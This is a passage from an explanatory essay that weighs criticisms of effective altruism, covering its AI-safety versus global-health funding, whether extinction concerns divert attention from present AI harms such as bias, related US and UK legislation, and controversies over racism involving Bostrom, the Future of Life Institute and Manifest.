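In the Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis says that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million to global health and development. He argues that the AI money mainly supports a "self-selecting community" of researchers and activists through conferences, think tanks and fellowships.

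The $490 million looks right, since Moore's estimate implies about $500 million. The $150 million is probably much too low. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, and 35% of that would be about $350 million for global health. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) gives a total of over $400 million for people and farm animals. If about $100 million of that went to farm animals, some $300 million went to people, though a little of that may have gone to causes such as American housing.

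Davis took his figures from a public database of the movement's grants, which might list money that Coefficient Giving sends through GiveWell under GiveWell's name to avoid counting it twice. If so, that would explain most of the gap, because GiveWell used $128 million of the foundation's money in its 2025 grants. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco first concluded from similar data that the movement's grantmaking was in steady decline, but withdrew the conclusion after readers supplied missing data. One reader suspected that Open Philanthropy's own database lacked as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risk.

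The word "increasingly" in the headline fits 2025 better than 2026. Four months before the article came out, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. The grant for nets in the Congo, which it partly funded, is nearly twice the figure Davis reports for the foundation's global health giving over a whole year. But Coefficient Giving calls the increase a "one-off surge", so it doesn't show that the balance has shifted back permanently.

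The share of Coefficient Giving's money that funds the movement itself depends on what is counted. Moore puts the foundation's spending on effective careers and giving at about $10 million a year, or 1% of its total, and the 2026 budget for that area at about $30 million. These figures leave out recruitment for AI safety. Kairos, which trains people for that field, announced a $50 million grant from the foundation for two years' work. Counting all spending on catastrophic risk, as Davis nearly does, raises the share to 50%, which is too high because it includes pandemic preparedness and research by scientists with no tie to the movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Jaan Tallinn's money, is even more concentrated on AI, which received about 86% of its 2025 grants according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

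Davis is right about who receives the money directly. A malaria grant mostly buys nets and medicine for people the donors will never meet, while an AI-safety grant mostly pays the salaries of graduates who resemble the donors. According to its letter, Coefficient Giving has funded the training programme MATS since it was a student side project. MATS now takes around 100 fellows at a time, and over 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. Berger discloses that his wife works at MATS, which shows how small the field is but doesn't prove favouritism.

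Paying researchers is self-serving only if their research doesn't help anyone else, so the argument again depends on tractability. Davis thinks the field has no workable plan for making AI safe and that several of its techniques have mainly made AI more capable. Berger, by contrast, says that better models made it easier to test safety ideas in 2025 and that the main shortage was of money and people. If Davis is right, the 0.01 in the worked example should be close to zero or negative, and effective altruists should, by their own method, spend the money elsewhere.

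His argument about neglectedness is weaker. He says that few problems in history have had more money behind them, and cites Anthropic's stock-market listing. But most of the money invested in an AI company pays for building AI, and only its spending on safety should count when judging how neglected AI risk is.

### Recipients who don't decide

The critics' best reply to the movement's record of saving lives is that Black people can benefit from its giving without having power within it. A Nigerian child, for example, can benefit from a grant that no Nigerian had a say in. Few of the movement's members live in Africa, and its largest funders are American.

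Effective altruists can answer that most of the beneficiaries are under five and too young to serve on a grant committee, but their parents and health ministries could. GiveWell has taken some account of the views of people in poor communities. In 2019 the research firm IDinsight surveyed about 2,000 people in such communities in Kenya and Ghana on how they would trade off saving lives against raising incomes. Many placed a very high value on young children's lives, which supported GiveWell's emphasis on them. GiveWell then used the answers to set its moral weights, but gave them less influence than its own donors' answers.

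Cash transfers would let recipients decide for themselves, and GiveWell's figures allow a rough estimate of how much less good they would do than its grants. GiveWell's benchmark is an old estimate of how much good a dollar of cash does for a very poor household. It now estimates that cash does three or four times that much good. GiveWell (2026) puts the average 2025 grant at 16 times the benchmark, so by its own estimates those grants did four or five times as much good as cash. If that is right, giving all the money as cash would respect people's choices, but many more children would die. A parent might well prefer nets, but few parents have had the chance to say so, and GiveWell's estimate rests partly on values that outsiders chose.

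Including decision-makers from the affected places would matter more for AI than for malaria, because AI funding depends much more on the funder's judgement. Trials can correct a funder in Oxford or San Francisco who is wrong about bed nets, but there are no such trials for AI.

### Institutions and justice

Some critics reject effective altruist reasoning altogether. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021), Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School, argues that the movement owes its success to being compatible with political and economic institutions that cause some of the harms it addresses. She grants that many members are sincere but calls the movement "a straightforward example of moral corruption". She also thinks talk of doing the "most good" is confused because it assumes a neutral standpoint from which someone could add up every value.

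Crary's main example is animal advocacy. Groups that the movement's evaluators rate highly gain money, while others lose it or change their missions to suit the evaluators' measures, and many advocates keep quiet for fear of offending funders. Brenda Sanders has promoted vegan food in Black neighbourhoods in Baltimore. In *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), which Crary co-edited, Sanders argued that the movement's approach fails community-based work like this. Building trust in a neighbourhood takes years and produces few measurable results, so a funder who wants to spare the most animals per dollar will probably pass it over.

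The usual answer, which the philosopher Brian Berkey defended in 2018, is that nothing in effective altruism favours existing institutions. If changing a law or an economic system would do the most good, members should work on that, and they sometimes do. Olvera notes that they funded campaigns to ban the pesticides most often used in suicides and to remove lead from paint. Coefficient Giving was an early funder of the American campaign for more housing, and it backs pressure on companies to improve conditions for billions of farm animals. Like these efforts, the criminal-justice programme aimed to change rules and institutions.

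Crary could reply that such reforms leave the larger economic order unchanged, including the technology fortunes that pay for the grants. That is largely true, but whether it is a serious fault depends on whether campaigns against that order would help anyone, which she would need to show. Effective altruists also point out that people who refuse to compare causes still have to choose between them when money is short. But donors can choose in other ways, such as starting from what they owe or letting the people who suffer an injustice set the priorities.

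Effective altruism spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI risk, so it is willing to fund work whose benefits it can't measure, contrary to what many of its critics say. It therefore can't consistently turn down a civil-rights group because the benefits are too hard to measure. It would have to argue that the expected benefits are smaller, and give estimates that the group could dispute.

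## Does concern about extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Respectable voices have argued for years that talk of extinction is a distraction. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the critics, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that in 2024 a House of Lords committee considered the fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

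Whether concern about extinction crowds out present harms depends on how much attention those harms would have received without it. Suppose a legislature held 30 hours of hearings on biased algorithms last year, and this year holds 50 hours on bias and 200 on extinction. Bias now gets a fifth of the time. If it would have had 40 hours without the extinction debate, the debate gave it 10 more. But the debate took away 20 hours if bias would otherwise have had 70, even though its total rose from last year.

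The public's attention, researchers' careers, foundations' budgets and legislators' calendars are also limited in different ways. A person can worry about both extinction and present harms, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other. Evidence about one of these resources is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), ask whether talk of extinction makes politicians focus on the future, and whether that focus would distract them from current harms. They find the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown. This is decent evidence against a large loss of attention, but it can't rule out that attention to present harms would have grown faster without talk of extinction.

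### Headlines and worry

The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

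Some participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks. Others saw headlines about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

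The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows the same headlines' effect on people's views of immediate harms, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1–5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
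| Their likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Their impact | 1–10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few effects would look large by chance. After they corrected for this, only the rise of 0.18 was clearly significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold.

Study 3 makes a fall of that size unlikely, at least among Americans. It was larger, and each participant answered questions about every harm instead of one picked at random. Its reported p-value implies that the true effect on perceived impact probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4. But Study 3 had no British participants, so it can't show whether the earlier fall was real among Britons.

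Participants also remained more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Similarly, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested which messages move people to act on a sample of 1,063, reports that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. A message that does so poorly is unlikely to be drawing attention away from the others.

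Some people in AI safety go further and think that worrying about one AI risk makes people worry more about others. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* states this view in its title. The rise of 0.18 fits this view, but the effect was smaller in Study 3 and no longer significant after the correction.

Participants in the experiment, however, could rate both dangers as serious, whereas a senator with one free hearing slot has to choose. The experiment also supplied the headlines, while a real newspaper that leads with extinction may drop a story about a wrongful arrest. And it tested one exposure to five headlines, not years of coverage or a lobbyist's weekly visits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, concludes that the result counts against the idea that talk of extinction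 simply distracts individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Two fields that rarely meet

AI safety has overtaken AI ethics at the main research conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%).

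The number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213. Their share of all papers rose only from 4.6% to 6.0%, because the conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period. Papers focused on race quadrupled, from 17 to 69. This growth would be unlikely if ethics had lost many researchers to safety. The critics' case is a little stronger without the three conferences devoted to ethics. At the other seven, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025, well below safety's 6.4%.

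Most of the new safety papers aren't directly about extinction. Nearly three quarters deal with how models work inside, how to attack them, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Some researchers study how models work inside because they fear a catastrophe, and the count leaves out the preprints and company reports where much safety work appears. Still, companies had commercial reasons to want well-behaved chatbots after 2022, and would probably have paid for a lot of this research even without concern about extinction.

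Silva and Oduro's own complaint is about whose harm counts as a catastrophe. Only eight of the safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their sorting rules partly explain this, because the rules put most papers on social bias under ethics.

Better evidence is that only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers describe racial harm as a safety problem. Several of the others show that filters for toxic language, or the training meant to align chatbots with human preferences, disadvantage speakers of African American English. The papers present this harm as an ethics problem even though the filters and training are safety tools, so a safety researcher who doesn't follow ethics research could easily miss it. Critics who say the field has a racial blind spot can cite this as a specific example.

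AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own groups. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and reports that 83.1% of collaborations are between researchers of the same kind. This probably overstates the split. The figure is 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so the higher overall number must come partly from collaborations among people who work in both fields. About half of the researchers with two or more papers worked in both.

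Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the fields depend on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 53%, so most of this concentration is typical of co-author networks.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers and also found that 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mention the other field. It classes 95.4% of papers as disengaged, meaning they neither address the other field's arguments nor combine its concerns with their own. A language model did the initial scoring. The two researchers then checked a sample and changed some of their own judgments after reading the model's reasons, so the exact percentages deserve some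 caution.

Few papers in either field rejected the other field's whole approach, but ethics papers did so more than four times as often (1.48% of all ethics papers, against 0.34% of all safety papers). Safety papers were more likely to try to combine the two fields (2.14%, against 1.19% of ethics papers). Many of the papers that combined them were about values, such as whose morals a chatbot should follow. Researchers in both fields are also interested in explaining how models reach their answers, in better tests and in audits.

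None of this shows that researchers are leaving AI ethics for AI safety. Some graduate students have presumably switched, since they can write only one thesis and safety fellowships are generous. A researcher could find out by checking what everyone who published on AI ethics before 2022 has published since.

### Foundations' money

AI safety gets more philanthropic money than work on present harms. Coefficient Giving alone put about $157 million into technical AI safety in 2025. The closest counterpart on present harms is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year.

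Only part of that money will go to the harms in this dispute. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, members have to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, artists, work and personal security. A project to protect illustrators from imitation would count as much as one on biased policing. If half the money went to AI ethics, Coefficient Giving's technical grants would still be three times as large.

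The coalition's shared fund is much smaller than its pledge. Cummings (2026), in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, reported that the fund stood at a little over $18 million in May 2026, with $8 million already awarded to 12 organisations and $10 million set aside for an open call. The rest of the pledge presumably has to come through the members' own grants, some of which they might have made anyway.

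Much of the funding data is missing for both AI safety and AI ethics. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, is based on Coefficient Giving's public grants and has no total for the others. Nobody has a good figure for what AI companies spend on safety or on fairness. AI ethics also developed largely in universities, which pay many of its researchers' salaries, while AI safety developed mostly outside them and depends more on grants. Comparing only philanthropic money therefore exaggerates the funding gap.

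A funding gap doesn't show that concern about extinction took money from present harms unless a funder would otherwise have spent that money on them. Coefficient Giving probably wouldn't have. When it stopped funding American prison reform, it was comparing the results with those of malaria charities. If it stopped funding work on AI risk, most of the money would probably go to global health, pandemics or farm animals.

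The Packard Foundation comes closer to being an example of money diverted from present harms. It belongs to Humanity AI, but its page *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants, totalling $450,000, for international meetings of scientists on AI safety. The 2026 grant of $150,000 came from the foundation's programme on just societies, democracy and rights. Another group could have used that money to fight biased algorithms, although $150,000 is a tiny sum for a foundation of Packard's size.

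Concern about advanced AI can also bring in money for other problems. In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) gives the budget as $10–30 million. The money won't help anyone in Detroit, but it will go toward AI's effects on ordinary people, and it comes from a funder whose interest in AI began with catastrophic risk.

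### What the laws cover

American laws and bills tend to deal with either catastrophes or discrimination, and seldom with both.

| Law or bill | Harm it mainly addresses | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters | Developers and users assess the risks, tell people when AI helps decide, and offer an appeal |
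| California's SB 53 (2025) | Incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage | The largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents; whistleblowers get protection |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as SB 53 | Safety plans, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Senate bill) | Loss of control, use as a weapon and similar dangers | Developers submit their most advanced models for testing before release |
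| AI Civil Rights Act (bill in Congress) | Discrimination | Companies test algorithms for bias before and after use |

SB 53 relies heavily on plans that companies write themselves. These plans typically promise safeguards once a model poses a biological or cyber threat or could escape control. Silva and Oduro found that most plans have no such trigger for racial bias, with NVIDIA's and Cohere's as exceptions. The law thus gives official standing to dangers that companies and safety researchers chose, which usually don't include bias.

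That doesn't mean SB 53 kept California from adopting a law against bias. State rules on discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect the same autumn Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. He did veto a bill that would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers, but business groups had fought that bill for their own reasons. Other states have mixed the subjects. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* mentions a 2025 Texas law among the states' responses to federal inaction. That law bans AI built with the intent to discriminate, but under it unequal results alone don't prove intent, so the ban probably wouldn't cover a tool like the hospital algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer studied.

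Bills against algorithmic bias were failing in Congress before extinction became a topic there. Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and 2022, and it failed to pass both times. Senator Chuck Schumer held nine forums on AI in 2023, and only one concerned doomsday scenarios. Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and AI in high-stakes decisions.

By autumn 2026 the competition for legislative time looked more real. The FRONTIER Act, which Fortune (2026) describes as a bipartisan proposal for overseeing the most advanced systems, was before the House. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's warnings had made some lawmakers pay attention. Gold's sources thought a safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. If Congress passes one AI law in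 a session, and that law is about catastrophe, a civil-rights bill has to wait. But the AI Civil Rights Act had little chance of passing a Republican Congress anyway, so the loss was probably small.

Some legislators work on both present harms and extinction risks. Senator Ed Markey, who introduced the AI Civil Rights Act, had earlier introduced a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons. In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act and a law against addictive social media feeds for children. He was one of five state lawmakers who called on AI companies to slow down in *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). These few examples can't show that worrying about extinction makes legislators do more about bias, but it clearly doesn't prevent them from working on it.

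### Who took bias off the agenda?

The British government provided what looks like the clearest case of displacement. When it set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the institute would study everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech or bias, which is the critics' main concern. The institute kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks, which are among the safety movement's concerns.

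The timing suggests another explanation. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The Trump administration was hostile to anything resembling diversity policy and by then preferred the word "security" to "safety", and Britain wanted good relations with it. The institute also took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, so the government wasn't simply shifting its attention from present harms to future ones.

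The Trump administration targeted both AI safety and AI fairness. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI, which had covered dangerous capabilities as well as discrimination. In March, *Wired* reported that new instructions for scientists working with the American AI Safety Institute dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked the scientists to reduce "ideological bias". *The Fulcrum* says the administration's AI Action Plan rolls back Biden-era safety standards and threatens states that regulate AI.

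The Trump administration has been especially hard on work against bias. In April 2025 the president told federal agencies to stop enforcing, as far as possible, rules against practices that have unequal effects but no proven intent to discriminate. Those rules are the natural ones to use against an algorithm that is not given a person's race. In a December order he attacked Colorado's law by name, arguing that it might force AI models to give false answers. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy against "suppression of accuracy" in AI, probably as a result of that order, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) filed comments on it. The court challenge to the Colorado law came from xAI and the Justice Department, not from safety campaigners.

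This explains the retreat from bias work much better than concern about extinction does. The safety agenda may still have made the retreat easier in Britain, because a government that wanted to drop work on bias could keep its institute and have the staff work on dangers that sounded more serious.

### Existing laws and new ones

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, objects to the reasoning behind concern about extinction. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), says that safety and accountability work could in theory inform each other. But it argues that multiplying even a small chance of extinction by all future generations means no violation of rights today can ever count as much, and that one way of thinking "is designed to override the other".

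This criticism fairly describes the arithmetic but not how money is allocated. Coefficient Giving doesn't let one calculation decide its whole budget. SB 53 doesn't depend on concern for future generations either, since its threshold for catastrophic harm is 50 people.

Loi and colleagues also argue that human rights violations could themselves lead to catastrophe, by weakening democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a common threat. They think this chain of events is about as plausible as a machine escaping control, and suspect that longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They admit that this needs more research. If they are right, longtermists' own concern about catastrophe gives them a reason to fund work on present harms.

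AlgorithmWatch wants new tools, such as assessments of how a system affects people's basic rights. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, an article in the left-leaning *American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) ask why anyone should panic when the country could use its existing laws. They call "mass panic" the most hostile setting for good policy. They also fear that Dario Amodei's proposal to let the biggest companies coordinate a slowdown could create a cartel, and they suspect that the companies' finances may be the real reason for wanting to slow down.

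Existing law does cover much of what the critics complain about. Robert Williams won his settlement from Detroit without an AI statute, and Derek Mobley is suing Workday under ordinary employment law. When she led the Federal Trade Commission, Lina Khan said that existing laws have no exemption for AI. Tech Policy Press describes American courts using product liability, the law on defective goods, against social media companies whose designs harm children. But its conclusion is the opposite of Wimbish and Dayen's. American law has shielded internet companies from many lawsuits since 1996, and courts and governments are only now reacting to social media's harms. The article argues that lawmakers shouldn't repeat that mistake with AI.

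Lawsuits also come after the damage. Nobody could sue over an extinction, and a disaster that killed thousands might cost more than the company responsible could pay, so safety campaigners want testing before release. Victims of bias struggle to sue too, because a rejected applicant often doesn't know that software made the decision, and can't prove discrimination without seeing how it treated other applicants. Both groups therefore need outsiders to test systems, companies to disclose what they find, and courts to hold them liable. An inspector given access to a new model for a bioweapons test could run Valentin Hofmann's dialect test on it the same day.

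The overlap is limited by whom the laws cover. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a few companies with very large models, but much of the discrimination comes from employers, landlords, hospitals and police departments using fairly simple software. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer studied was a modest statistical program, and no law written for frontier models would have applied to it.

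## How has the movement handled racism in its own circle?

In 1996 Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student at the London School of Economics, wrote to an email list about future technology that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". He added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He expected most people to think he was racist if he talked like that, and used a racial slur to show how the sentence would sound to them.

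Bostrom later founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and gave longtermists the concept of existential risk. He wrote the email thirteen years before effective altruism began, so the movement should be judged on how people reacted when the email came to light in January 2023.

### Bostrom's apology

The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's harshest critics, found the email in 2022. In the Truthdig article *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres describes asking others on the list whether it was genuine. One of them was Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's long-time collaborator, who apparently warned Bostrom. Bostrom then published the email himself.

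In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom called the email disgusting and said it did not represent his views, "then or now". He had also apologised within a day of sending it. He deplored the unequal schooling, food and health care that can hold back people's abilities, and listed charities he had supported, including the Black Health Alliance. But he left it to others to debate whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, because it was not his field.

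Torres concluded that Bostrom still believed white people were more intelligent. That goes too far, because someone who says he doesn't know may be telling the truth. Torres also describes the email as claiming a genetic difference, but the part Torres quotes mentions average IQ without giving a cause. Still, Bostrom's "then or now" is hard to reconcile with an email in which he said he thought the sentence was true.

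The genetic question is also less open than he implied. Genes help explain why test scores differ within a population, but it doesn't follow that they explain a gap between populations. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this with a bag of mixed seed. If a gardener sows one handful in rich soil and another in poor soil, the differences in height within each plot come from the seeds, but the difference in average height between the plots comes from the soil.

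Modern genetic scores don't solve this problem. In a 2018 study by James Lee and colleagues, a score built from many genetic variants explained about 11% of the variation in schooling among Americans of European descent, but less than 2% among African Americans. Because the score works so differently in the two groups, it can't be used to determine which has the higher genetic potential. The gap in average test scores between Black and white Americans also narrowed in the late twentieth century, much faster than genes could have changed. Mainstream genetics therefore doesn't support the idea that Black people are innately less intelligent.

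### How the movement and Oxford responded

Bostrom was close to effective altruism. His institute had long shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Open Philanthropy had given it millions of dollars. The movement's organisations could condemn him or stop funding his institute, but they could not discipline him because Oxford employed him.

The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom on 12 January, the day after Sandberg posted a link to the apology on Twitter. *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023), a single paragraph posted to the movement's forum, said that all people count equally and called Bostrom's words "recklessly flawed and reprehensible".

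Many members disliked the statement. In the most popular comment, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong blog, denied that "all people count equally" was a core belief of the movement. He argued that different minds, such as those of fish or future computers, might matter to different degrees, though he expected any variation among humans to be small. Others replied that the sentence meant only that one person's wellbeing is as important as another's, as utilitarians have said since Bentham. Another commenter accused the Centre for Effective Altruism of "publicly knifing" a colleague, and someone answered that trust shouldn't mean staying silent about bad behaviour. A leader of the Centre later apologised for posting a text drafted as a quote for journalists, but was glad that the Centre had said something.

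Votes on the forum suggest that many members disliked both Bostrom's apology and the Centre's reply to it. In *Bostrom apology*, the forum's index of posts on the affair, the Centre's statement has a score of 12. *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, in which the pseudonymous member titotal called Bostrom's apology one of the worst they had ever seen, has 151. An anonymous call for him to step down as director has 97, and a post titled *Criticizing Bostrom Stifles Honest Discussion* has −2. The scores don't show how many members voted each way, because established members' votes can carry more weight.

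Oxford took longer. According to EdCentral, the university condemned the views in Bostrom's email "in the strongest terms possible" and opened an investigation. The philosophy faculty rejected the views and the language. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quoted someone named Ogunnoiki, who complained that the department seemed to be protecting Bostrom more than its Black students. In August the investigators told Bostrom that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that they thought his apology was sincere. Their findings are evidence in his favour, although he has published only an extract of them.

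Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. The faculty had already frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, so the email can't have started the trouble, though it may have made the institute harder to save.

### An offer to a far-right foundation

In August 2022 the Future of Life Institute promised $100,000 to a foundation that the Swedish online newspaper *Nya Dagbladet* was setting up. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, signed the letter making the offer. Expo, a Swedish anti-racist magazine, obtained the letter through a public records request and revealed the offer the following January. According to VICE World News, *Nya Dagbladet* had published Holocaust revisionism and endorsed a neo-Nazi group.

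The Future of Life Institute says in its *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) that it first took the newspaper for a right-of-centre one critical of the establishment, and liked its opposition to stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden. A later check found that the paper had endorsed "ethnopluralism", the idea that ethnic groups should live apart. The institute says it rejected the proposal in November, a month before journalists first contacted it, and never paid anything.

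The institute describes the letter as a non-binding statement of intent, the fourth of seven steps towards a payment. But in it the institute told the newspaper's editor that the money would follow once he had registered the foundation, so he had good reason to think it was his. Tegmark's brother had also written for the newspaper. The institute says the brother was never paid and would not have received any of the grant. That answers the charge of nepotism, but it doesn't explain why the institute failed to learn what the newspaper published when it had a personal contact there.

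The November date comes from the institute's own account. If it is right, the institute corrected its mistake without outside pressure, which makes carelessness a much better explanation than sympathy with the far right. The institute afterwards promised to look into the staff and history of unfamiliar applicants before approving them in principle.

The Future of Life Institute works on the same dangers as effective altruists, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds much AI-safety work, co-founded it. But Elon Musk and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin were among its biggest donors, and the movement's main organisations didn't run it. One member, commenting on a forum post by Jens Nordmark, said the case would be significantly different if the Centre for Effective Altruism or Open Philanthropy had made the offer. When the institute posted its explanation on the forum, another member thought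 some people owed it an apology for assuming the worst.

### Speakers at Manifest

The organisers of Manifest, a prediction-market festival held in Berkeley in June 2024, knowingly chose controversial speakers. One was the political writer Richard Hanania. In 2023, HuffPost had revealed that he once wrote for white-nationalist websites under a pseudonym, and he had said he no longer held those views. After the festival, *The Guardian* reported on its links to people who promote race science.

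In *Why so many racists at Manifest?* (2024), the festival's organisers acknowledged inviting "a handful of controversial speakers", but said attendees had rated the event 9 out of 10. In *Against the Guardian's hit piece on Manifest* (2024), Bentham's Bulldog listed factual errors in the newspaper's report. These errors are a reason to distrust the report's details, but the organisers themselves confirmed the invitations.

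A few speakers can change who comes to an event. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee's account, describes people there as very friendly but says the speakers had attracted a significant number of people who mainly wanted to discuss subjects such as eugenics. Suppose 25 of 500 attendees come mainly to argue about race. If 50 of the others stay away the next year and 25 more people come to argue about race, that group's share rises from 5% to over 10%, even though the organisers haven't invited any more such speakers. The festival's rating might not fall, because the people who stayed away don't fill in the feedback form.

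People from Manifold, a prediction-market company that had received money from the FTX Future Fund, ran Manifest. It wasn't an effective altruist event, and the attendee saw few effective altruists there. Its closest tie to the movement was the venue, which belonged to Habryka's organisation, Lightcone. Later in 2024 Habryka told donors that Lightcone had lost the support of Open Philanthropy, until then its largest funder. The foundation pulled out of several other areas at about the same time, so it isn't clear how much Manifest contributed to the decision.

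### The TESCREAL argument

Torres and Timnit Gebru, who also criticises the movement's priorities on AI, trace such episodes to origins that effective altruism shares with six other sets of ideas. In a 2024 paper they grouped the seven under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds, and singularitarians expect a superhuman machine fairly soon.

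DAIR, Gebru's institute, summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as arguing that the race to build human-level AI grew out of the British and American eugenics movement, that racism and other prejudices from that movement remain widespread among the people building this AI, and that they use talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that the paper distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children, while in the second they hope to improve people through technology.

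Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, also by Torres, traces longtermism back to eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and California later forcibly sterilised about 20,000 people. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted transhumanism and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In the 1990s the Extropians formed the first organised transhumanist movement, and Bostrom wrote to their email list. His later work on existential risk led some effective altruists to longtermism.

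Huxley does connect eugenics to transhumanism, and Bostrom connects transhumanism to longtermism, but effective altruism became associated with these movements later. In *Against TESCREALISM*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that effective altruism goes back to William MacAskill and Toby Ord, not to eugenicists. MacAskill and Ord began with charity for the global poor and drew on Peter Singer's essay about famine, so the criticism that the movement descends from eugenics fits its longtermist wing much better than its malaria work.

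Intellectual ancestry also doesn't show what anyone believes now. Galton helped to invent correlation and regression. Ronald Fisher, another eugenicist, worked out the principles of the randomised experiment, which researchers have used to test bed nets and to expose racial bias in hiring. The historian Diane Paul showed in *Eugenics and the Left* (1984) that many socialists also supported eugenics. Huxley co-wrote a book attacking Nazi racial theories and helped to found the World Wildlife Fund.

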